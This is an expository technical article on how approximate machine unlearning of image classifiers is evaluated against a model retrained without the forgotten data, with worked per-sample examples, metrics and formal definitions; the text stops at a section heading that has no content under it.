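# Judging approximate machine unlearning sample by sample against a retrained model

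## Machine unlearning and how it is usually scored

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the research since then has dealt with neural networks that classify images. The result is hard to check because nobody can tell from a network's weights whether a particular image still affects them. Researchers therefore compare the model's behaviour with that of a second model trained without that image. They usually compare a few averages over thousands of samples, but a finer comparison looks at each forgotten sample separately.

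The main reason to remove data from a model is that someone has asked for it to be deleted. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data (*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*). *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) cites both the GDPR and California's privacy law as motives for the research. Erasure is one of the data protection rights that people exercise most often, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) by the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy authorities. In 2025, 32 of those authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Under the GDPR, a request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and the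 organisation can refuse it under five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe a public competition they built around a model that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some of the people whose photographs were used to train the model then ask for their data to be deleted. Deleting the photographs from a disk is easy, but removing their influence from the model is harder, because training has already used every photograph to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Deep networks memorise information about specific examples, as Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, and tracing how one example changed the weights is an open problem.

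Besides privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues list other reasons to remove data: outdated examples, wrong labels, samples planted by an attacker, and harmful bias. The motive changes what counts as success. Someone removing a bias may want the model never to give the old answer again, so the more errors it makes on the removed data, the better. For a privacy request, they argue, the model should make only as many errors on the removed data as a model never trained on that data, because conspicuously bad performance on a person's photograph can reveal that the photograph was in the training data.

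### The data and the models

A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the samples whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a request to delete a random tenth of them gives a forget set of 5,000 and a retain set of 45,000.

Three models then come into play. The original model is the one that learned from all the data. The retrained model starts from scratch and learns from the retain set only; some papers call it the oracle. The unlearned model is what an unlearning method makes out of the original model, and the hope is that it behaves like the retrained one. (A formal definition of unlearning puts bounds on how different the two may be.)

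Exact unlearning guarantees that the forget set has no remaining influence. Retraining achieves this by construction but requires a full training run. SISA, an earlier design that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny describes, reduces the computation by dividing the data into shards and retraining only for the shards that held the deleted samples. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if the deleted samples are scattered over all the shards, SISA takes as much computation as ordinary retraining, and that such composite models may also perform worse.

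Approximate unlearning changes the original model's weights directly and aims to get close to the retrained model with much less computation. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 without a tenth of the data took about 43 minutes, while most of the approximate methods took under three. But approximate methods generally come with no guarantee, so the user has to measure how well they worked.

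### From raw outputs to the true-class probability

Most of those measurements start from a classifier's probabilities. For each image, the network computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the raw scores for one image are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat.

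The true-class probability is the probability that the model gives to the sample's correct label, even if the model predicts a different one. If the picture shows a cat, this probability is 0.844. If it shows a dog, the probability is 0.114 and the model is wrong. Training usually works by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for one sample is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, or about 0.17 for the cat and 2.17 for the dog. Lowering the loss on a sample therefore raises its true-class probability. A model tends to be more confident about pictures it has trained on than about similar ones it has not, and unlearning has to remove this extra confidence.

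### Five approximate methods

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, trains the original model for a few more epochs (passes through the data) on the retain set alone. The reasoning, given by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, is that networks tend to forget data they are no longer trained on, so the model should gradually forget the forget set. In experiments by Kurmanji and colleagues, the model mostly failed to forget this set, although it stayed accurate on everything else.

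Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set by moving the weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The method is very fast, but because it uses only the forget set, it has no natural stopping point (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *FaLW*) and can easily go too far.

Random labelling replaces the correct label of every sample in the forget set with a random one and fine-tunes the original model on the relabelled samples. The model learns to give answers that conflict with its original training.

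SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as the "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student". It alternates between epochs that push the student's probabilities away from the teacher's on the forget set and epochs that keep them close on the retain set. This can produce far more errors on the forget set than privacy requires, so a variant with "rewinding" returns to the saved version of the student whose error on the forget set is nearest to the error on comparable held-out samples.

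SalUn (saliency unlearning) updates only some of the model's weights. Fan and colleagues compute how strongly the loss on the forget set responds to each weight and freeze the less responsive weights (by default, half of them). They then apply random labelling to the rest while continuing to train on the retain set.

### The whole-set scores

Three of the usual scores are accuracies of the unlearned model. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model classifies correctly, retain accuracy is the share of the retain set, and test accuracy is the share of images that were in neither set. Many papers instead report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus forget accuracy.

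The fourth score comes from a membership inference attack, a test that predicts from a model's outputs whether a sample was in its training data. Papers score the attack in different ways, so their numbers are easy to misread. Kurmanji and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish the losses of forgotten samples from those of test samples, and report its accuracy. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and means the classifier can't tell forgotten samples from unseen ones. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, where the forget set contained some of the images of one class, the attack was 54% accurate against the retrained model, 65% against the original, and 78% against SCRUB without rewinding. Unlearning too aggressively had made the forgotten samples easier to identify than they were in the original model. Rewinding lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%.

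Jia and colleagues instead report the share of the forget set that an attack classifies as outside the training data, so a higher score suggests fewer traces. Fan and colleagues use the same measure, and on CIFAR-10 the retrained model scores only 12.88%. Such a score means little by itself, because the attack classifies about 87% of the forget set as training data even though the retrained model never saw any of it.

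Such simple attacks can also be unstable. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) found that adding or removing a few samples could move four of the attack's five indicators to any value between 0 and 1, even though this barely changed the ratio of training to test data. The fifth indicator stayed near the level of random guessing until the ratio crossed a threshold, then jumped to 0 or 1.

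All four scores therefore need to be compared with the retrained model's. Jia and colleagues state that an unlearning method does well when it comes close to the retrained model, and that a higher unlearning accuracy is not in itself better. A good method can have high forget accuracy, because a retrained model that has learned what cats look like will also recognise most of the cats in the forget set.

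The average gap condenses the comparison into one number. For each of the four scores, take the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model, then average the four differences. Here are two of the methods that Fan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth of the data to forget, in percent and with their unlearning accuracy converted to forget accuracy:

| Score | Retrained | Random labelling | Gap | SalUn | Gap |
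|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 94.76 | 92.39 | 2.37 | 97.15 | 2.39 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00 | 99.67 | 0.33 | 99.62 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | 94.26 | 92.83 | 1.43 | 93.93 | 0.33 |
| Membership inference | 12.88 | 37.36 | 24.47 | 14.39 | 1.51 |
| Average gap | | | 7.15 | | 1.15 |

For random labelling, the average gap is (2.37 + 0.33 + 1.43 + 24.47) / 4 = 7.15. The fourth gap differs by 0.01 from the result of subtracting the scores, presumably because of rounding. SalUn has the smallest average gap in the comparison, at 1.15. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods comes from the attack score, which is the least dependable of the four.

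The four scores are not always independent either. In the main results of Yu and colleagues, forget accuracy and the attack score add up to 100%, within rounding, for the retrained model and for seven of the nine existing methods they tested, so the average gap counts forget accuracy twice for those seven methods. For example, fine-tuning on the image collection Tiny-ImageNet has a gap of 61.33 points on both scores.

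### What the averages hide

Because the average gap uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether a method scored above or below the retrained model. Fan and colleagues also ran a harder test, with half of the training data to be forgotten. The average gaps were nearly equal, at 6.79 for fine-tuning and 6.65 for random labelling. But the attack classified about 2% of the forget set as unseen data after fine-tuning and 42% after random labelling, compared with 19% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning had left too much of the forget set's influence in place, while random labelling had apparently overshot.

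Looking at the signed scores would catch that case, but not errors in opposite directions that cancel out within one model. Suppose the retrained model gives two forgotten pictures true-class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, and the unlearned model gives them 0.55 and 0.95. Both models classify both pictures correctly with an average probability of 0.75, so their forget accuracy and mean confidence match, even though the unlearned model's probability for each picture differs from the retrained model's by 0.40.

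SalUn's column in the table may be an example of this. Its forget accuracy is higher than the retrained model's, which suggests that it has forgotten too little, but the attack classifies slightly more of its forget set as unseen, which suggests the opposite. The differences are small and the attack is crude, so this is weak evidence at most. Triantafillou and colleagues used a more demanding measure of their own and found that two methods can have similar overall scores but behave very differently on many individual examples.

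An average over everyone else's photographs is of limited interest to the person who asked for deletion. Yu and colleagues sort the possible results for a single sample into three, based on the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label. The model can remain more confident than the retrained model, which never saw the sample (under-forgetting), closely match it (faithful forgetting), or end up less confident (over-forgetting). Whole-set scores don't show which of these happened to each sample in the forget set.

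## Why a model retrained without the data is the reference

Removing a sample's influence means producing the model that would have existed if the sample had never been in the training data. Retraining on the retain set produces exactly that model. The forgotten samples cannot have affected it, but it still learns from the retained samples. The retrained model therefore shows how much the unlearned model should forget and how much it should keep.

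The original model and the forget set don't always contain enough information to work out the right result. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that two datasets can produce the same trained model and still require very different models after the same deletion. As a toy example, suppose that "training" means storing the largest number in the dataset. The datasets {9, 8} and {9, 2} both produce the model 9. Once the 9 is deleted, retraining gives 8 for the first and 2 for the second. The right result depends on the remaining data, so it can't be worked out from the original model and the deleted number alone.

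### Exact and approximate matches

Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in a random order, so two retraining runs on the same retain set end with different weights and slightly different output probabilities. Because there is no single retrained model for the unlearned model to match, the formal definitions compare distributions, meaning all the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is.

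Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖F) the retrained one. U is the unlearning method. Exact unlearning, in the definition that Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) use in *Attribute-to-Delete*, means that for every forget set

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D∖F).

An unlearning method can match the average output of retrained models without being exact. Suppose retraining gives one picture a true-class probability of 0.6 in half of all runs and 0.9 in the other half. A method that always gives it 0.75 has the right mean, but retraining never produces that value.

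Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. A method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖F) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) is in R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. R could be, for instance, all models that give a certain picture a true-class probability above 0.9. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. With both at zero, the definition is that of exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if 40% of retrained models fall in R, then between about 35% and 45% of unlearned models must do so too.

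The definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one person's data. Triantafillou and colleagues scored their competition using a practical reading of it, in which an examiner receives one model and has to guess whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. When ε and δ are small, the examiner cannot keep both kinds of error rare. If the two error rates are equal, each is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For the values above, that minimum is 47%, barely better than tossing a coin. With ε = 3, it falls to 5%.

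A large network has millions or billions of weights, so nobody can check the definition directly. Researchers check a consequence of it instead. If the two distributions of models match, the distributions of any output also match, including the true-class probability of one forgotten picture. The reverse doesn't hold, since models with different weights can give that picture the same probability. One retrained model is only one draw from its distribution, so a careful comparison uses several.

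### Why zero confidence is the wrong goal

A retrained model still recognises many of the forgotten images, so reducing confidence on them to zero would overshoot. How many it recognises depends on what is left in the retain set. Yu and colleagues removed 30% of the training images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. They repeated this with forget sets that were the same size but increasingly long-tailed, meaning that a few classes supplied most of the images. An exponent γ sets the imbalance, and at γ = 0 all classes contribute equally.

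| Imbalance γ | Retrained model's forget accuracy (%) | Retrained model's test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11 | 59.74 |
| 1/2 | 50.36 | 57.71 |
| 1 | 19.30 | 50.70 |
| 3/2 | 4.43 | 48.13 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 47.12 |

In the balanced case, the retrained model does about as well on the forget set as on the test images, as expected, since it was trained on neither. At γ = 2 it gets almost none of the forget set right, presumably because the retain set has few or no images from the classes that lost the most. A forget accuracy of 2% for an unlearned model would be close to the target in the last row but far too low in the first.

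The right target also differs between samples. Georgiev and colleagues attribute gradient ascent's lack of a stopping point to "missing targets". The method has no access to the loss a retrained model would have on each picture, and the best moment to stop for one picture may be too early or too late for another.

Pushing confidence too low can also damage the rest of the model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, built forget sets of 3,000 images that differed in how closely they were mixed with the retain set in the network's internal representation. All the methods they tested did worse when the two sets were more mixed, and random labelling and SalUn did very badly. They hypothesize that when a forgotten image lies close to a retained one, forcing a wrong label on the first also changes the model's output for the second.

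### Which samples should change

The memorization score measures how much a model's success on a training sample depends on having trained on that very sample. Vitaly Feldman introduced it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For sample i, with image x and recorded label y, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without i predicts y for x].

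The probabilities here are shares of training runs, not the softmax probabilities of one model. Perhaps 99% of models trained with an ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" classify it correctly, as do 98% of models trained without it, because the dataset has plenty of other cats. The photograph's score is then 0.01. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" only by memorising the picture. If 95% of models trained with it give that answer and 1% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.94.

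After unlearning, the model's output for the ordinary cat should barely change, and the model should stop classifying the other cat as a chair. Zhao and colleagues point out that the original model already resembles the retrained one on samples with low scores, so there is little or nothing to unlearn for them. Samples with high scores need a large change, and most of the methods they tested did worse on these.

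Measuring the score by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Images with scores near 0 included clearly typical ones, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Of the 50,000 training images, 18,099 scored above 0.25. On the much larger ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. So retraining without a forget set drawn at random from such data should noticeably change the model's predictions on a large minority of the forgotten samples and have little effect on most.

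However, the score measures the effect of removing one sample, while a deletion request may remove thousands. Suppose a dataset holds two nearly identical photographs of an unusual object. Each has a low score because the model can learn the same thing from the other. If both are in the forget set, the retrained model may fail on both. Retraining without the whole forget set captures this combined effect, which adding up the individual scores would miss.

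Correct unlearning can also make a model less accurate on images outside the forget set. Feldman and Zhang identified memorised training images that strongly helped the network classify particular test images, and retrained without them. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images that the removed images had helped with. Had the removed images been a forget set, an unlearned model that kept its old accuracy on those 888 would still have depended on them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) likewise conclude in *Position* that a model should lose a skill it gained from the forget set to the extent that the retrained model lacks it.

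### When the forget set is only part of the problem

This assumes that the forget set contains everything whose influence must be removed. That is often true of a deletion request, but someone who wants to remove a concept or behaviour may have only some examples of it. Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. They call removing the effect of training on the given examples "untraining", and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

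The reference for untraining is the usual one, a model retrained without the forget set. For unlearning in their sense, the reference is a model retrained without any training examples of the concept, including those outside the forget set. The two references are the same if the forget set already contains all of those examples.

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of simple shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars do. After perfect unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars. The choice of reference can therefore reverse the verdict on a sample. Suppose a model retrained without the two circles and the star gives a forgotten circle a true-class probability of 0.9, and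 a model retrained without any circles or stars gives it 0.1. An unlearned model that gives it 0.9 has forgotten the circle faithfully by the first reference but has badly under-forgotten it by the second.

Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 mislabelled images in the training data and the model's owner has found 200. A model retrained without those 200 still learns from the other 800 and may well keep the fault they cause, so an unlearning method could match it perfectly and leave the fault in place. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others in which methods designed for fully known corrupted data failed catastrophically when only part of it had been found. The proper reference would be a model retrained without any of the 1,000 images. A researcher who planted them can build that model, but the owner can't without knowing which the other 800 are. For some abilities,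 the reference may not exist even in principle. Edge detection, for example, can arise from so many different images that no natural subset of the data accounts for it.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which is matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would use other names for goals such as refusing harmful requests. The dispute is mostly about vocabulary, since both papers tie claims of success to an explicit reference. A model retrained without the forget set is a suitable reference for deleting particular records or removing known bad labels, but not for removing a behaviour based on a handful of examples.

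### Similar samples left in the retain set

Privacy is harder to protect when the retained data includes samples similar to the forgotten one. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made slightly altered copies of chosen images from three standard collections, including the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They trained models with and without the copies, then deleted the chosen images and retrained from scratch. Before and after retraining, they used an attack that reconstructs training images from a model and measured how closely the reconstructions resembled the deleted images.

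On MNIST, when the training data contained no copies of the deleted images, the pictures recovered by the attack resembled those images far less after retraining. When copies stayed in the retain set, the attack still recovered pictures very similar to the deleted ones. A similar pattern appeared in language models trained on questions and answers with many paraphrases, but those tests covered only approximate methods because retraining required too much compute.

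Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining fails to remove a sample's full influence. They reach this conclusion only because they define "influence" more broadly, to include information that the sample shares with others. By the definitions above, the retrained model cannot have failed, because it was never trained on the deleted image and learned the shared information from the copies. Yoon and colleagues argue of duplicates in general that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to produce information that remains in data it is allowed to use.

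The experiment is small, with three deleted images in the MNIST test, and the near-copies were made from those images. But the problem matters in practice, because a person whose photograph has been deleted gains little if the model can still reproduce it from a near-copy. The remedy is to add the near-copies to the forget set and retrain without them too, which is in effect what Xu and colleagues propose for images. This enlarges the deletion request, but the result is still judged against a model retrained without the forget set.

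### Could another model serve as the reference?

Georgiev and colleagues observe that retraining with the original recipe is a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference, because any distribution of useful models would do as long as it doesn't depend on the forget set. The distribution could come from a different training algorithm, or from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

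Chourasia and Shah (2022) had already argued in *Forget Unlearning* that matching a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for deletion. It is not necessary because a company could answer every request by releasing the same untrained model, which contains no information about the deleted data, even though it is useless and nothing like a retrained model.

Chourasia and Shah argue that retraining without the data is not sufficient when people decide what to delete after seeing the released model. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database, which holds either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, the owners of the negative numbers ask for deletion; otherwise the owners of the positive numbers do. The first database has the sum −1, loses −2 and −1, and gives 2 after retraining. The second has the sum 1, loses 1 and 2, and gives −2.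 Anyone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum alone whether the database contained −1 or 1, although that number is gone and the retraining was exact. Chourasia and Shah therefore require the released model to be indistinguishable from something independent of the deleted record, which retraining doesn't guarantee when requests depend on earlier releases.

The wider choice of references makes sense for a privacy guarantee, but the original recipe has a strong advantage for judging individual samples, because the forget set is then the only systematic difference between the original and the retrained model. Suppose the original recipe typically gives an unseen picture a true-class probability of 0.80, and a better network gives it 0.93. With the better network as the reference, an unlearned model that has forgotten the picture perfectly would seem to have over-forgotten it by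 0.13, and one that still remembered it might seem to match. Georgiev and colleagues themselves use the original training algorithm for their reference unless they state otherwise. Yoon and colleagues recommend matching the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as run length and step size. For a model trained in several stages, the recipe also includes the order of the stages.

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers have to use a substitute for the retrained model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, takes its target from the original model's predictions on held-out images. The original model was trained on the forget set but not on these images, so its predictions on them show how it handles unfamiliar images.

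## How the deviation and its three outcomes are defined

With a retrained model at hand, judging one forgotten sample takes a single subtraction. Yu and colleagues give the rule as Definition 1 of their paper on FaLW, an unlearning method that adjusts how hard it pushes on each sample. Write p_u for the unlearned model's true-class probability, p_r for the retrained model's, and τ_i (tau) for a small positive tolerance for sample i. The outcome for that sample is

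- under-forgetting if p_u > p_r + τ_i,
- faithful forgetting if p_u is within τ_i of p_r, in either direction,
- over-forgetting if p_u < p_r − τ_i.

The deviation is p_u − p_r. It is positive when the unlearned model is more confident than the retrained model and negative when it is less confident. A deviation equal to the tolerance counts as faithful.

The subscript on τ_i means each sample may have its own tolerance. This is useful because some pictures get nearly the same probability in every retraining run, while the probability for others varies. The definition doesn't fix a value, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

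Yu and colleagues use "Unlearning Deviation" only for under-forgetting and over-forgetting, so in their terms a faithfully forgotten sample has none, though it can still have a small numerical deviation. Later in the paper, they also use τ without the subscript as an exponent in the formula that makes FaLW react more strongly for classes with few forgotten samples. This exponent is unrelated to the tolerance, although they tune it to between 0.1 and 0.2, which would be plausible values for a tolerance.

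The "true class" is the label recorded in the training data, even if that label is wrong. For the cat photograph labelled "chair", p_u and p_r are the probabilities of "chair".

### Five samples worked through

Here are five invented samples with a tolerance of 0.05 for each:

| Sample | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 | Faithful |
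| B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 | Under-forgotten |
| C | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 | Over-forgotten |
| D | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Faithful |
| E | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 | Faithful |

The mean deviation is −0.14 / 5 = −0.028, well inside the tolerance, because the large errors on B and C nearly cancel. Accuracy doesn't reveal these errors either. If a probability above 0.5 counts as correct, both models score three out of five, the retrained model on A, C and E and the unlearned model on A, B and E. The mean absolute deviation of 0.22 does show that something is wrong, but not on which samples or in which direction.

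*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another check, proposed by Cao and Yang, which counts how often the unlearned and retrained models give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Here it would detect B and C, where one model is right and the other wrong. But it would miss a sample that went from 0.55 in the retrained model to 0.95 in the unlearned one, because the predicted class is the same. It could also count a change from 0.51 to 0.49 as a failure.

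Sample A was within tolerance before any unlearning. The original model gave it 0.99 and the retrained model 0.97, a difference of 0.02, so it would have been judged "faithful" even if the model had been left unchanged. A faithful outcome therefore shows that the unlearned model is close to the target, but not that the unlearning method had any effect. The other four samples started between 0.28 and 0.93 above their targets. D and E are real successes, and D is the larger because its probability had to fall from 0.95 to almost zero.

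Measuring how much of the distance from the original to the retrained model each sample has covered can exaggerate small errors, because it divides by a distance that may be small. By this measure, B has covered 24% of the distance and E 92%. A has covered 150%, though it overshoots by only 0.01 in probability.

Wang and colleagues use a more careful scale of this type. Their membership score is 1 when the model still fits a sample as closely as the original model did, and 0 when its response relies only on what it learned from other data. To estimate the score, they take models that never trained on the sample and fill in a series of steps between their responses and the original model's. They then estimate how likely the unlearned model's response is to exceed the responses at each step and average these probabilities, giving more weight to the steps nearer the original. The scale suits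 a search for leftover influence, but the score cannot be negative. A response far below those of all the comparison models, like the one for C, scores about 0 and appears completely unlearned, so detecting over-forgetting requires a signed difference.

### Samples that can fail in only one direction

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation must lie between −p_r and 1 − p_r. D has a retrained probability of 0.02, so its deviation can't be lower than −0.02. This is within the tolerance, so D can never be over-forgotten. A can never be under-forgotten, because its retrained probability is 0.97 and its deviation can't exceed 0.03, which is also within the tolerance.

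Over-forgetting is impossible when p_r is no larger than the tolerance, and under-forgetting is impossible when p_r is at least 1 minus the tolerance. On the most long-tailed forget set that Yu and colleagues tested, the retrained model recognised under 2% of the forgotten images. Many of those images probably had retrained probabilities close to zero, so finding little over-forgetting there would be weak evidence that a method is careful. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model is right about most forgotten images and often nearly certain, so many of them can't be under-forgotten at a tolerance of 0.05, however little the method does.

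### Probability or log-odds

Whether A and D are close to their targets depends on the scale. Increasing the true class's probability p by 0.01 halves the probability left for the other classes if p starts at 0.98, but hardly changes it if p starts at 0.50. Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), account for this difference. They equal the raw score of the true class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other raw scores. For the cat picture with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, that is log(54.6 / (7.4 + 2.7)), or about 1.69. Raising the cat's raw score by 1 always raises the log-odds by 1, but it raises the probability by 0.09 if it starts at 0.844 and by only 0.006 if it starts at 0.99.

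In log-odds, the deviations of the five samples are:

| Sample | Deviation in probability | Deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| B | +0.45 | +2.14 |
| C | −0.60 | −3.04 |
| D | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| E | +0.03 | +0.13 |

B and C fail on either scale. Of the other three, E has the largest deviation in probability but the smallest in log-odds. With a tolerance of 0.5 in log-odds, D would count as over-forgotten, because the unlearned model's odds on the recorded label are about half the retrained model's.

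Probability is the better scale for judging how the model behaves in use. People who rely on its answers will rarely care whether it gives a label a probability of 1% or 2%. A tolerance in probability is also easy to explain, and tiny numerical differences near 0 or 1 can't change the verdict.

Log-odds are better than probability for judging privacy, because an attacker can exploit differences that no ordinary user would notice. Suppose every model trained on a certain picture gives it a probability of 0.999, and every model trained without it gives 0.99. The gap in probability is 0.009, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the sample counts as faithfully forgotten before unlearning starts. Yet anyone who knows the two values can tell the models apart every time. The gap in log-odds is 2.3, more than five times the gap of 0.41 between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60.

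Log-odds also suit statistical tests based on many models. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class. They collected each picture's true-class probability from 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. They converted the probabilities to log-odds and fitted a normal distribution to each group. Their attack compares how likely a new model's value is under each distribution. Raw probabilities would fit a normal distribution badly wherever they pile up just below 1. Georgiev and colleagues also compare distributions of log-odds, which they call the "margin".

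Log-odds exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, because they grow without limit in magnitude there. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3, as does moving from 0.99 to 0.999, although the first change may be only noise from training. In practice, a probability very close to 1 can also round to exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store any number between about 0.99999994 and 1. Computing the log-odds from the raw scores avoids the rounding but not the exaggeration.

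Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with a related scale, −log(−log p). It behaves almost exactly like log-odds near 1, and they chose it because it separates models that are all highly confident. They found it too sensitive there, so they added a small constant inside the outer logarithm, which stops the value from growing beyond a limit. (A second, much smaller constant does the same near zero.) With the first constant at 0.01, a value they typically use, the scales compare as follows:

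| Change in probability | Size in probability | Size in log-odds | Size on Wang and colleagues' scale | Same scale with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Such choices can change a verdict. Wang and colleagues give the example of an easy picture that even models not trained on it classify with near certainty. On their scale from 0 (forgotten) to 1 (fully fitted), a model with 0.99 confidence on this picture had a membership score of 0.31 without the limit and 0.67 with it. They consider the higher score more reasonable. The limit may not account for the whole difference, though, because the first score used 128 comparison models and the second used only one.

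Definition 1 measures deviation in probability, which works for most purposes. But it is most lenient near 0 and 1, where a privacy attack can exploit very small gaps. When data is deleted for privacy, samples whose probability under the retrained model is near 0 or 1 need a second check in log-odds.

### Does training on a sample always raise confidence in it?

Yu and colleagues add two propositions to the definition. One is that a model trained on a sample is at least as confident in that sample's label as a model trained on the same data without it. They infer from this that, in ideal unlearning, the model's confidence starts at or above the target and falls steadily until it reaches the target, where the method should stop.

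The proof is short. Write L_R for the total loss on the samples that stay and ℓ_i for the loss on sample i. The original weights θ_o minimise L_R + ℓ_i, and the retrained weights θ_r minimise L_R alone. Each set of weights does at least as well as the other at its own task:

L_R(θ_o) + ℓ_i(θ_o) ≤ L_R(θ_r) + ℓ_i(θ_r)

L_R(θ_r) ≤ L_R(θ_o)

Adding the two lines and cancelling L_R gives ℓ_i(θ_o) ≤ ℓ_i(θ_r). A lower loss means a higher true-class probability, so the original model is at least as confident in the true class of sample i as the retrained model.

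This argument holds only if both models have reached the lowest possible loss. In practice, training stops after a set number of epochs and different runs end at different points, so neither inequality is guaranteed for a particular pair of models. Yu and colleagues write that the result "generally holds", which is a fair description of a tendency.

The proof also removes a single sample, whereas a forget set may contain thousands. To extend it, replace ℓ_i with L_F, the summed loss over the whole forget set. The same two steps give

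L_F(θ_o) ≤ L_F(θ_r).

So the original model's total loss on the forget set is no higher than the retrained model's, but the inequality doesn't bound the loss on any one sample. The original model may give some forgotten samples a lower probability than the retrained model does, provided that higher probabilities on other samples offset this.

For example, suppose the forget set consists of eleven copies of one blurry picture, ten labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat". The summed loss on the eleven copies is lowest when the model gives the picture a probability of 10/11 for dog and 1/11 for cat. Suppose also that a model retrained without any of the copies gives each label a probability of 0.5. The summed loss is 3.35 for the original model and 7.62 for the retrained one, which satisfies the inequality. But for the copy labelled "cat", the true-class probability is 0.09 in the original model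 and 0.5 in the retrained one. By Definition 1, the original model has "over-forgotten" this copy by 0.41 before any unlearning has started, and unlearning should raise its true-class probability.

If only the copy labelled "cat" were removed, the other ten would push the probability of "cat" towards zero, in line with the proposition. The reversal comes from deleting the group together. It should be uncommon in random forget sets, where few images affect one another so strongly, but it is more likely when someone deletes many similar pictures with inconsistent labels. A method that only ever lowers confidence on the forget set will get such samples wrong no matter when it stops.

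### Do methods that use only the forget set go too far?

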